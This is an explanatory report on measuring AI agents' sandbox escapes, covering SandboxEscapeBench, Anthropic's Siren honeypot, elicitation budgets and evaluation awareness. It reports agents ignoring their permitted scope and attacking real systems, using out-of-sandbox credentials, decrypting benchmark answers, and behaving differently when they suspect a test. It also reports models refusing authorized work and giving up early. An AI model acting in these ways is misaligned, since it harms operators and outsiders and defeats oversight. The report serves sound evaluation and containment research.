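An environment that works at the start of a run may fail later because the agent can break it. When Marchand and colleagues gave newer models much larger budgets, some agents crashed the sandbox during an attack and could do nothing more. An automatic scan flagged 75 failed runs that ended in a series of identical errors typical of a dead machine or container. In 18 of them, the whole virtual machine had stopped responding, and in the other 57 the damage affected only the container or the software that manages it.

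The researchers count these runs as failures because the agent didn't get the flag, and because a crash would expose the agent in a real deployment.

A benchmark could instead exclude crashed runs as technical errors. The last column of this table shows how that would affect the scores.

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs with a crash | Score if crashes are failures | Score without crashed runs |
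|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 Pro crashed the sandbox in 19 of its 30 failed runs. The same calculation would be less reliable for this model because errors in OpenAI's service also interrupted 11 of its runs.

Excluding the runs that crashed would imply that Mythos Preview escapes whenever the sandbox doesn't crash. It would also reward destructive methods, because an agent could crash the sandbox without lowering its score. Finally, it would make the benchmark easier for some models than for others. Crashes usually followed attacks on the kernel or on the software that runs the container, so the excluded runs would come disproportionately from the harder tasks.

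Counting crashes as failures also has a drawback. A model that found the right flaw and nearly succeeded gets the same result as one that found nothing. Marchand and colleagues' argument about detection is also a little inconsistent with the rest of their benchmark, which has no monitoring and doesn't require stealth. An agent loses no points for being noisy unless it crashes the machine. Their first reason, that the agent didn't get the flag, is better. They report the crashes separately, so readers who care more about potential skill can recalculate the results themselves.

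A broken sandbox can also make an agent look unwilling. Phrases that resemble a refusal appeared in 35.6% of GPT-5.5's runs, but most of them came after a crash, when the model was declining to continue in a broken environment. Some agents tried to tell the evaluators what had happened, and others began guessing flags. Evaluators who count refusals without checking for crashes could overestimate how cautious an agent is.

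### The outer sandbox

Like SandboxEscapeBench, Siren has an outer layer around the sandbox under test. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that Siren runs 26 kinds of flawed sandbox inside a hardened one. The outer layer mainly protects everyone else, but a strong one can also help keep the score valid.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to find vulnerabilities in some software. Instead, it gets out of its container, reads the answers on the host and reports them all correctly without having analysed the software. The paper concludes that the environment has to be more secure than the target, because otherwise the agent may find it easier to attack the test than to do it. It recommends keeping the answers where the agent has no permission to read them, and continually testing the outer protections against the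 agents they have to contain.

That last recommendation matters because a barrier with no known flaw may still have an unknown one, as OpenAI's package proxy did.

### Checking the network before a run

An outer sandbox gives little protection if somebody has mistakenly left it connected to the internet. After its three July disclosures, Anthropic wrote that carefully checking every path to the internet before the evaluations could have helped reveal the problem sooner. In September, it said it believed none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

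Evaluators who control internet access disagree on how much to allow. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but lets agents in hacking tests install software packages and visit a few approved sites. It found that agents mostly used the internet to install packages, and that blocking everything could understate what they can do in realistic conditions. This is a reasonable compromise for measuring skill, but OpenAI's agents got out through a package service in July. AISI has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time, though it used to be standard in its cyber ranges. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

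Evaluators could also run the SandboxEval programs before letting a model into the sandbox, since some of them try to contact outside machines.

### Telling the agent what is true

The prompt is part of the environment, and an error in it can change what the test measures. CAISI found two problems with its own prompt for CVE-Bench. The prompt was too strict because it prohibited models from looking up more details about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it fair for them to download and study the software's source code. It was also too loose because it didn't say that models had to use the specified vulnerability. The new version permits the download and states that causing the right outcome by another method will count as a failure.

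CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce and no others. If the rules are vague, some models will interpret them generously and others cautiously, and the scores will partly reflect that difference. A model that keeps to the spirit of the task may score lower than an equally skilled one that doesn't.

In Siren, O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. But OpenAI's agents had received a clear rule about which weakness to use, and many ignored it. CAISI therefore recommends enforcing the rules by discarding runs that break them or having a reviewer model mark those runs as failures.

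*ScopeBench* (2026) takes a related approach, reporting both agents' raw ability and how well they stay within their permitted scope. It confirms violations automatically where it can and estimates the rest from judgments of the transcripts. Across eight models, raw ability ranged from 12.2% to 81.1% and estimated adherence to scope from 34.4% to 86.7%. A benchmark that reported only raw ability would give a model full credit for tasks it had solved by leaving its permitted scope.

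### Anthropic's requirements for evaluation partners

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices that combine several of these safeguards. It asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to the practices, and says it follows them internally.

By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the access keys for that service must stay outside the sandbox. Partners must verify this setup before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its scope.

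Before the evaluation begins, partners should have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to escape. If the model escapes, it must stop and report it. People should supervise the model closely, and it should have no internet connection and ideally a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and one of them could expose a weakness that a short test missed. Partners should also confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle.

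The prompt has to state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If the operators have left access open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the agent to conclude that the real systems it finds are simulated. During the run, a monitor that has been given the permitted scope must follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must end the exercise and alert a person if the agent goes outside that scope.

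These practices cover both faults in the environment, as well as some risks to outsiders that have little to do with scores. Anthropic's post doesn't explain how the company will check that its partners comply.

### Which benchmarks report these safeguards

| Safeguard | Published escape benchmarks that report it |
|---|---|
| A documented weakness, introduced on purpose | SandboxEscapeBench, SandboxBench and Siren |
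| A reference solution | SandboxEscapeBench, for all 18 tasks |
| A hardened outer layer | SandboxEscapeBench and Siren |
| A check that successes followed the intended route | SandboxEscapeBench, with detailed results for the first nine models only |
| A check of network paths before every run | Apparently none |
| An accurate account of the network and the permitted scope | Siren, as a measure whose effect it tests |

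Two of SandboxBench's challenges were impossible in the published run, which shows why the second row matters. SandboxEval isn't in the table because it has no agent whose measured skill the environment could distort. SandboxEscapeBench is missing from the last row because its prompt doesn't describe the network and sets almost no limits on what the agent may do.

The missing network check is part of a wider gap. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) found that the field had no tested protocol for evaluations that switch off a model's usual safeguards. Such a protocol would cover containment, tests of outgoing connections, scope, oversight and the conditions for stopping a run. Anthropic's practices, released the following month, address most of these, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of how well they work together.

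## How does elicitation effort change the result?

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability. They choose the prompt, the tools, the number of tokens and attempts, and whether to switch off the model's safeguards against hacking. A capability score depends on these choices as well as the model, so it can change while the model stays the same. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved results about as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power.

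A low score therefore gives only a lower bound on ability. Escaping by the intended route shows that an agent has the skill, but an agent that fails doesn't necessarily lack it. It may have run out of tokens, refused to continue or given up. All of these happened in SandboxEscapeBench, and the analyses Marchand and colleagues published with their scores give some idea of how much each one matters.

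### Larger token budgets

For each model, Marchand and colleagues calculated the share of runs that would have succeeded if every run had been stopped at a given number of tokens. This requires no extra runs, because a run counts as a success at any budget larger than the number of tokens the agent had used when it got the flag. The method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller limit.

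Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the testing company Irregular, found the same pattern in other hacking tasks. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern held exactly, that model would gain a little over five percentage points when its budget doubled from 2 to 4 million tokens, and the same amount when it doubled from 25 to 50 million.

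Many runs of SandboxEscapeBench cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of attempts. At that price, an agent that succeeds in one run out of five costs about $5 per escape. Irregular proposes using this cost per success to measure whether an attack is affordable. As the token budget grows, the cost per success usually falls at first because more runs succeed, and later rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

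The logarithmic trend is an average over 18 quite different weaknesses, and individual tasks may not follow it. On one misconfiguration task, the successful runs all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the task requires a minimum amount of work. On another, successful runs ranged from very short to very long, which looks more like a search that depends on luck. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at a small budget, such as 100,000 tokens, doesn't show that the model can't exploit a weakness.

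Extra tokens help much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks that evaluators already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the usual maximum added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, increasing the budget several hundredfold also added only 0.3 points.

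AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that agents benefit most from extra compute when they can check their own work, for instance by running code or testing an attack. An agent looking for a flag can do that. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and also found that performance rose with the logarithm of the compute budget, with no observed plateau.

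A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the time skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on tasks that take an hour, though the variation around this trend was large. If the trend applies to container escapes, the budget of 2.5 million tokens in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench would have been tight for the tasks that an expert expected to take one to two hours. Some of the zero scores at the higher difficulty levels may therefore reflect the budget.

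### Telling the model what is wrong

Marchand and colleagues reran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a hint that named the type of weakness or the published flaw, to separate finding a weakness from exploiting it.

With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models a great deal, so finding the weakness seems to be the main obstacle early in a run. With more tokens, the hints still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks and greatly reduced the number of tokens it needed, but GPT-5 did about as well without them.

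Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learns useful things about its environment while exploring unaided, and that a hint may narrow its search too soon. A simpler explanation is that, given enough tokens, GPT-5 may find most of the weaknesses without a hint and then fail on the ones it can't exploit. That would fit its nearly all-or-nothing results, but the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

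The ranking of the two models depends on the prompt. They were level without hints, but a benchmark that gave hints would probably have put Opus 4.5 clearly ahead on the harder tasks. Giving hints makes the benchmark more useful for judging an agent that already has a description of the sandbox's faults, but less useful for judging one that starts with nothing.

### Refusing and giving up

Marchand and colleagues did not try to persuade models to continue after a refusal. Few models refused at the start. GPT-5.2 refused most often, on 4 of the 18 tasks.

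Refusals were much more common later in a run. An automatic search for typical phrases found them in about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs, 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 38% of GPT-5-mini's, but in no more than 8% of the runs by any of the three Claude models in the first round. Most refusals were conditional on further proof of authorization, although the prompt had already given permission. Models often resumed work after refusing and solved the task. One GPT-5-mini run contained 100 refusal messages.

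GPT-5.2 also gave up early in 92.3% of its failures, compared with 0% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 often stopped after 20 or 30 commands with a statement that the task was impossible or beyond its abilities.

The 92.3% is less precise than it looks. A reviewer model read one transcript per task for each model, and the percentage matches 12 out of 13 failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 99%. But a separate count of the software's automatic reminders to continue covers every run and supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 received hundreds of reminders per failed run, while the Claude models in the first round received none.

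Those reminders and the replies to them used up tokens. Nearly every failed run in the first round continued until the limit, even when the model had stopped trying long before. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 therefore used the same budget very differently. DeepSeek-R1 wasted its budget by inventing flags, and submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per run.

#### Is GPT-5.2 less able than GPT-5?

GPT-5.2 got the flag in 27% of its runs, about half as often as the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues call this a regression between versions.

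The whole gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 comes from five of the 18 tasks. GPT-5.2 solved two of them in some runs but not in others, failing six times in total, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain those failures. On the other three, GPT-5 succeeded in 14 of 15 runs and GPT-5.2 in none. We can't tell from these results whether GPT-5.2 was unable to escape or stopped before it had tried properly.

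An agent may also give up because it has run out of ideas, which would be a sign of low ability. A real loss of skill is possible, since AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. But GPT-5.2 also had some very long successful runs, so it didn't always give up when a task took a lot of work.

The safest reading is that GPT-5.2 escapes less often than GPT-5 when both get this prompt and these tools. That helps anyone planning to run GPT-5.2 in much the same way. But it is a poor reason to give GPT-5.2 a weaker sandbox, because a different prompt or a little more training might remove the refusals without making the model more skilled.

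### The 40-fold difference in budgets

The claim that models saturated the benchmark so quickly rests on comparing Opus 4.5 at 2.5 million tokens per run with Claude Mythos Preview at 100 million. Comparing them at the same budget would be fairest. Marchand and colleagues' paper plots success against tokens for old and new models together, so its curves include the newer models' results at 2.5 million tokens, but it gives no numbers for them. It also doesn't report any run of Opus 4.5 with more than 2.5 million tokens, so readers can't compare the two models at 100 million.

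Because the trend is logarithmic, the budget's effect can be roughly estimated by treating a 40-fold increase as about 1.6 tenfold increases. The table shows how much each tenfold increase would have to add for the budget alone to explain the newer models' higher scores.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Gain needed per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (52%) and Opus 4.6 (66%) | 14 points | About 9 points |
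| Opus 4.5 (52%) and Mythos Preview (84%) | 32 points | About 20 points |

McFadyen and colleagues' FrontierMath result, 11.7 points for a tenfold increase, would more than account for the first difference but not the second. AISI's example of a model going from 5% to 30% works out at about 18 points, which would account for most of the second as well. This calculation is inconclusive because the figures come from other tasks and the trend may not continue that far, but it does show that the benchmark is not good evidence that Opus 4.6 is better at escaping than Opus 4.5.

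The case for Mythos Preview is stronger because it doesn't depend on the unequal comparison. With the same prompt, tools and budget of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview scored 84% and Opus 4.6 scored 66%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, on a different set of hacking tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest in every attempt with the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens. Each would take an expert at least eight hours. In the same tests, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

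Mythos Preview is therefore probably a good deal more capable than the models of late 2025. The unequal budgets mainly affect the claim about the speed of progress. Even when every model has the same budget, the apparent speed depends on the budget's size. AISI measures progress by the length of task that models can complete, and for models released over the past year its trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With the larger budget, the estimated task length for the best models rises from about 2 hours to 14.

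Runs with the larger budget didn't establish the newer models' upper limit either. The models' success on the harder tasks levelled off, but Marchand and colleagues call this inconclusive because so many runs ended in a crashed sandbox. The median crash came 11% of the way through the run, and the remaining tokens were then useless.

### What the published guidance recommends

METR's (2024) guidelines for testing autonomous agents are meant to measure the abilities a model would have after moderate further improvement. METR gives three reasons for this. Someone might steal or retrain the model. If many people use it, some of them will find better ways to prompt it. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail a particular test while leaving most of the underlying ability in place.

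METR's evaluators start with a basic set-up, and if several versions of the model exist they use the one that performs best. They then sort the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and are easy to fix, such as ethical refusals, software bugs, and giving up with plenty of budget left. The evaluators fix the cause and repeat the run, or count it as a success.
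- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The evaluators try to reduce them on a separate set of practice tasks, but whatever remains in the actual test counts against the model.
- Trade-offs are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out. Evaluators may treat these in either way.

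By these rules, many of GPT-5.2's failures on SandboxEscapeBench would be spurious, and its 27% would be an incomplete measurement of its ability. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly call a real failure spurious, and underestimate it if they treat a spurious failure as real. Counting a run that ended in a refusal as a success assumes that the agent would otherwise have succeeded. That assumption is particularly strong in an escape test, because nobody knows whether the next step would have worked.

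METR also wants evaluators to read every run that scored below the maximum, explain what went wrong, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. As an optional check, they can test a model trained to hide its abilities unless given a password. A sound procedure should produce the same score with and without the password. METR called its recommendations reasoned guesses because it had not yet done a full evaluation this way.

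AISI's protocol is a checklist for experiments on elicitation. It includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping development tasks separate from final test tasks, and reporting attempts that didn't help as well as those that did. It also relates effort to the type of attacker. A criminal with little expertise and a well-funded expert team could get quite different results from the same model, so one level of elicitation can't represent both.

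Token budgets matter much more now than when METR wrote its guidelines. AISI and Irregular found that, until about November 2025, a larger budget rarely changed hacking test results because models got stuck early. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens no longer let a model solve more tasks.

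McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of success against tokens instead of a single score, along with the rules on attempts and feedback. Those rules can matter as much as the token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, letting models submit repeated answers raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 25.2 points with it.

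### The same set-up or the best one?

Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same set-up or to look for the best set-up for each. METR's guidelines favour the best one because they are meant to estimate risk. AISI measures the speed of progress using a simple agent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It says this understates what models can do, but accepts that so it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often on AISI's tasks that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

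Much of this disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear. Testing whether this year's models are better than last year's requires equal effort on both, while someone choosing a sandbox for a particular agent needs to know what that agent could do if a determined person got the most out of it.

Neither approach is neutral. An identical set-up can suit one model better than another, as the results for GPT-5.2 show. If evaluators instead search for the best set-up for each model, one model may score higher because they put more time or skill into its set-up. To track progress, McFadyen and colleagues propose a compromise in which evaluators apply the same rules to every model over a wide range of budgets. They note that this makes results comparable but does not guarantee that any model has shown its full ability.

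| Approach | Question it answers best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set-up and budget | Which model does better under these conditions? | It may favour models that suit the set-up, and a small budget hides what newer models can do |
| The same rules over a range of budgets | How does the difference between models change as they get more tokens? | It corrects for the budget but not for refusals, early stopping or an unsuitable prompt |
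| The best set-up found for each model | How strong must the sandbox be for this model? | Differences between models may reflect the evaluators' effort, and a better set-up may still exist |

SandboxEscapeBench used one fixed set-up within each of its two rounds, so its scores are best for comparing models from the same round. The scores are minimum estimates of what a model can do, which matters when judging how strong a sandbox needs to be. Even the best set-up might miss an ability that a model doesn't use because it detects the test.

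## How can one measure whether an agent leaves without being asked?

SandboxEscapeBench can't measure how often agents would leave their sandboxes without being asked, because its prompt tells every agent to escape. To measure that, evaluators have to omit the instruction but still give the agent a reason to leave. If nothing outside the sandbox were useful, a reckless agent might stay inside as reliably as a careful one.

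O'Rahilly and Kaviani built Siren to measure whether an agent leaves its sandbox without being asked, and published it on Anthropic's safeguards blog on 24 November 2026. It is a honeypot, a trap baited with something useful that the agent has no permission to take. Anthropic now runs the test on new Claude models before releasing them and uses the results to decide which behaviours to address.

### How Siren works

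The routine tasks come from software development and IT operations. The bait outside the sandbox may be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions contain no request to leave the sandbox and no permission to use anything outside it, but they do contain temptations, such as a deadline, a warning about the consequences of failure, or a request to search thoroughly.

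According to 杨, the 26 weakened sandboxes include Docker and gVisor containers, virtual machines, and sandboxes built directly from the Linux features that containers rely on. Combining the sandboxes with different tasks, bait and wording produced more than 1,700 scenarios. The scenarios are fixed, so every model faces the same test.

Siren's hardened outer sandbox has no connection to the outside world, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). Any apparent route to the internet therefore leads only to an imitation, and an agent that follows it can't break into a real company the way Claude models did during Anthropic's hacking exercises.

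In those exercises, the models were told to break into something. In Siren, nobody asks the agent to attack anything, so the results are easier to apply to ordinary work.

The larger Claude models can probably use the openings in these weak sandboxes, since older ones got through nearly every misconfiguration that Marchand and colleagues tested. That is less certain for a small model such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which might sometimes stay inside because it hasn't noticed the opening.

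Anthropic tested six models: Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5. It ran them without the safeguards it builds into its products. It didn't test other companies' models, so the results can't show whether Claude is more or less likely to leave a sandbox than its competitors.

### The three outcomes

Siren counts three outcomes separately. As an invented example, suppose an agent has to find out why last night's backup failed, but the log it needs is missing from its sandbox. A weakness in the sandbox lets the agent see a folder on the host that contains the log and an administrator's password.

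| Outcome | What counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside | The agent accesses something outside the sandbox, or tries to | It lists the contents of the folder |
| Use | The agent makes use of what it found there | It uses the log to diagnose the failure |
| Misaligned use | The agent uses outside material with no reasonable grounds for thinking the task allowed it | It logs in with the administrator's password and changes the backup settings |

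Whether using the log is also misaligned depends on the instructions. If the instructions were to search the whole machine, the agent could reasonably have thought that included the log. Using somebody else's password would be much harder to justify.

An agent has to reach outside before it can use outside material, and has to use that material to misuse it, so a model's rates can't rise from one row to the next. The next table gives the published rates, with two minimum values that follow from this rule.

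| Models | Reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | At least 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | At least 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models | 21% to 32% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

In 1,000 scenarios, one of the newest models would reach outside in 210 to 320 and misuse what it found in 6 to 16. Reaching outside is 13 to 53 times as common as misuse, depending on the model.

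Journalists have therefore reported the same results very differently. Cross's headline about agent escapes used 32%, the highest figure for the widest outcome. WIRED wrote that the newest models "fell for the honeypot" between 0.6% and 1.6% of the time. Those figures are for the narrowest outcome, but the wording sounds like a description of the widest, so a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that these models stayed inside their sandboxes in at least 98% of scenarios. Faisal's headline is the fairest of the three because it mentions both that Claude slips out and that newer models rarely misuse what they find.

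The choice of outcome also affects how much the models seem to have improved. Misaligned use fell from 25.8% in Mythos 5 to 1.6% or less in the newest models. But Mythos 5 must have reached outside in at least 25.8% of scenarios, and that minimum is in the middle of the range of rates at which the newest models reached outside. The fall in misaligned use therefore can't show that newer models leave their sandboxes less often. In their summary, O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe an improvement only in what models do once they are outside.

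There is less information about the middle outcome. Faisal gives figures for use of outside material, but they come from a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios that the article doesn't name. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of those scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If that evaluation resembles Siren, the newest models usually look outside and then leave what they find alone. The origin of the figures is too unclear to support any further conclusion.

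The right outcome to report depends on who will use the result. A company that runs agents near confidential files should care about reaching outside, because just opening a file can put its contents into the agent's transcript. A developer deciding whether a model's conduct has improved will learn more from measuring misaligned use, but this takes more judgement because careful reviewers could disagree about what a task reasonably allowed.

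### What made agents reach outside

The wording of the instructions affected the models much more than pressure did. According to Faisal, removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by at most 6 percentage points. Two other kinds of text had a much larger effect. One gave the agent wide powers over its machine, and the other asked for a thorough search and an account of what the agent had checked. Removing them lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

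That is a very large drop for models whose overall rates are between 21% and 32%, although the comparison may cover only the scenarios that contained such text. It suggests that much of the reaching outside came from agents interpreting their instructions broadly. A person put in charge of a whole machine and told to look everywhere might also open a folder the owner meant to keep private. The scenarios never gave permission to leave, but some came fairly close to implying it, which is a good reason to count misaligned use separately.

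Clear rules had the opposite effect. Anthropic added text to the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) that named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary. One rule was to stop and say so if the task required something the agent hadn't been given. The models then reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often.

杨 reports that the rate fell to about 2% or lower for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. That is a drop of at least roughly 90% from a starting rate of 21% or more, so the 68% drop presumably belongs to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1. The rules seem to have worked best on the models that already misused outside material least. Anthropic also tested a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands. With all three measures in place, no model's rate of misaligned use was above 0.1%.

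Faisal says the lesson is that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support that, because every sandbox in it is weak on purpose, with no sound one for comparison. According to 杨, Anthropic itself stressed that these measures don't replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better. O'Rahilly told WIRED that the company had added training on respecting boundaries, in the examples models learn from and in a few of the environments where they practise tasks for rewards. He said this "could be a driving factor". He also suggested that smarter models may resist temptation more often partly because they think the decision through.

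Even if the training caused the improvement, it may not fully carry over to situations unlike Siren. In *When an agent can escape*, the pseudonymous blogger claudenews (2026) worries that a model could learn the benchmark without learning the principle behind it. Nothing published suggests that Anthropic trained its models on Siren's own scenarios, but training on similar ones could have some of the same effect.

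### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave well in Siren because of evaluation awareness, the recognition or belief that it is being tested. This awareness may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal activity, so reading transcripts won't catch every case.

Test environments can contain many clues, as AISI found when an agent identified the institute from inside its sandbox. A honeypot may also look suspiciously convenient, since it offers a weak sandbox with exactly the missing password beside it.

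Evaluation awareness matters less in a test of capability. The evaluators have already told the agent to get the flag, and knowing that it's in a test doesn't give it the skill to exploit a kernel flaw. It could still deliberately do badly, which would make its score too low, or it could look for the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure information on the web, recognized which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Reviewers can spot that kind of shortcut in a transcript, because the agent has to act to get the answers.

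A test of propensity is more vulnerable because it measures what the agent chooses to do. An agent that stays in its sandbox because it suspects a trap can take exactly the same actions as one that would always stay.

Some simple arithmetic shows how large the distortion can be. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the agent believes it is being tested. Let *t* be its rate of misuse in those runs and *r* its rate in the others. The test then measures:

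*s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

Evaluators want to measure *r*, the rate at which the agent leaves without being asked when it believes the situation is real. The table compares three hypothetical agents that all suspect they are being tested in 80% of runs.

| Agent | Misuse when it suspects a test (*t*) | Misuse when it doesn't (*r*) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful in tests | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
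| The same in both | 3% | 3% | 3.0% |
| More careless in tests | 10% | 1% | 8.2% |

The top two agents get almost the same score, but one of them would misuse outside material in real work more than three times as often as the other. The agent with the worst score would be the safest of the three. To correct a measured rate, evaluators need to know how often the agent suspects it is being tested and how much that suspicion changes its behavior.

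#### How often do models suspect a test?

Models seem to be getting more suspicious that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects Anthropic's figures from its automated audits of model behavior. An AI investigator, which has tools for examining a model's internal activity, reviews each transcript. A judge then scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence links the awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

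Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI also found in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

The 43% leaves out audits in which Mythos 5.2 suspected a test but the evidence didn't connect this suspicion to anything it did. Those transcripts would score between 2 and 5. The model may therefore have suspected a test in more than 43% of audits. According to the post, confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the true frequency unclear. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is "more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations.

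#### How much does it change what they do?

There is less evidence about this, and it is mixed. According to cheema, Anthropic published little or nothing on whether the awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can make it behave much better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, in a honeypot that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

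Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even in some of the runs without the added sentence. If it did, and if suspicion makes it more careful, its rate in runs where it did not suspect a test would be above 34%.

The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative and chose the most telling comparison from earlier work. It also looked at whether models take shortcuts, not whether they leave sandboxes. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to be flawed. A model that has learned to recognize traps might behave this way, although one task is very little evidence.

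When WIRED raised the possibility that models behave better if they know they're being tested, O'Rahilly answered that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If that holds in Siren, evaluation awareness makes the published rates too high.

Both claims could be true, because a model that thinks it is in a test has reason to be careful if it believes somebody is grading its conduct, but reason to be careless if it believes nothing is real and nobody can get hurt. With the added sentence, peralice told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, whereas the Claude models in Anthropic's July incidents described the internet as a simulation and carried on attacking.

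Believing that a situation is real doesn't guarantee restraint either. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation.

### Do tempting scenarios overstate the risk?

The usual objection to a honeypot is that it must overstate how often agents leave their sandboxes without being asked. Siren combines a weak sandbox, a useful object just outside it and, in some scenarios, instructions that encourage a wide search. Most real tasks involve none of these. The models also ran without the safeguards that customers get.

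Anthropic presents the results as a measure of behaviour under pressure, and has said that they aren't the probability of an escape in real use. It also thinks incidents like those in July are unlikely in ordinary work, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

But claudenews argues that the scenarios are tempting in much the same way as real work, where an agent may lack a credential and find one lying nearby. The 2026 incidents partly support this, since many began when an agent couldn't complete its task by the intended route. However, Siren can't show how often such situations arise.

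Estimating a rate for real use requires knowing how often agents are in such a situation and what they do in it, and Siren measures only the latter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one real task in 10,000 offers both an opening and something useful outside, and that a model misuses the opening 1% of the time. Misuse would then occur in one task in a million, or about once a day on a service that handles a million tasks a day. The real counterpart of the one in 10,000 would be hard to estimate because operators often don't know that their sandbox has an opening.

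### Do suspicious models understate it?

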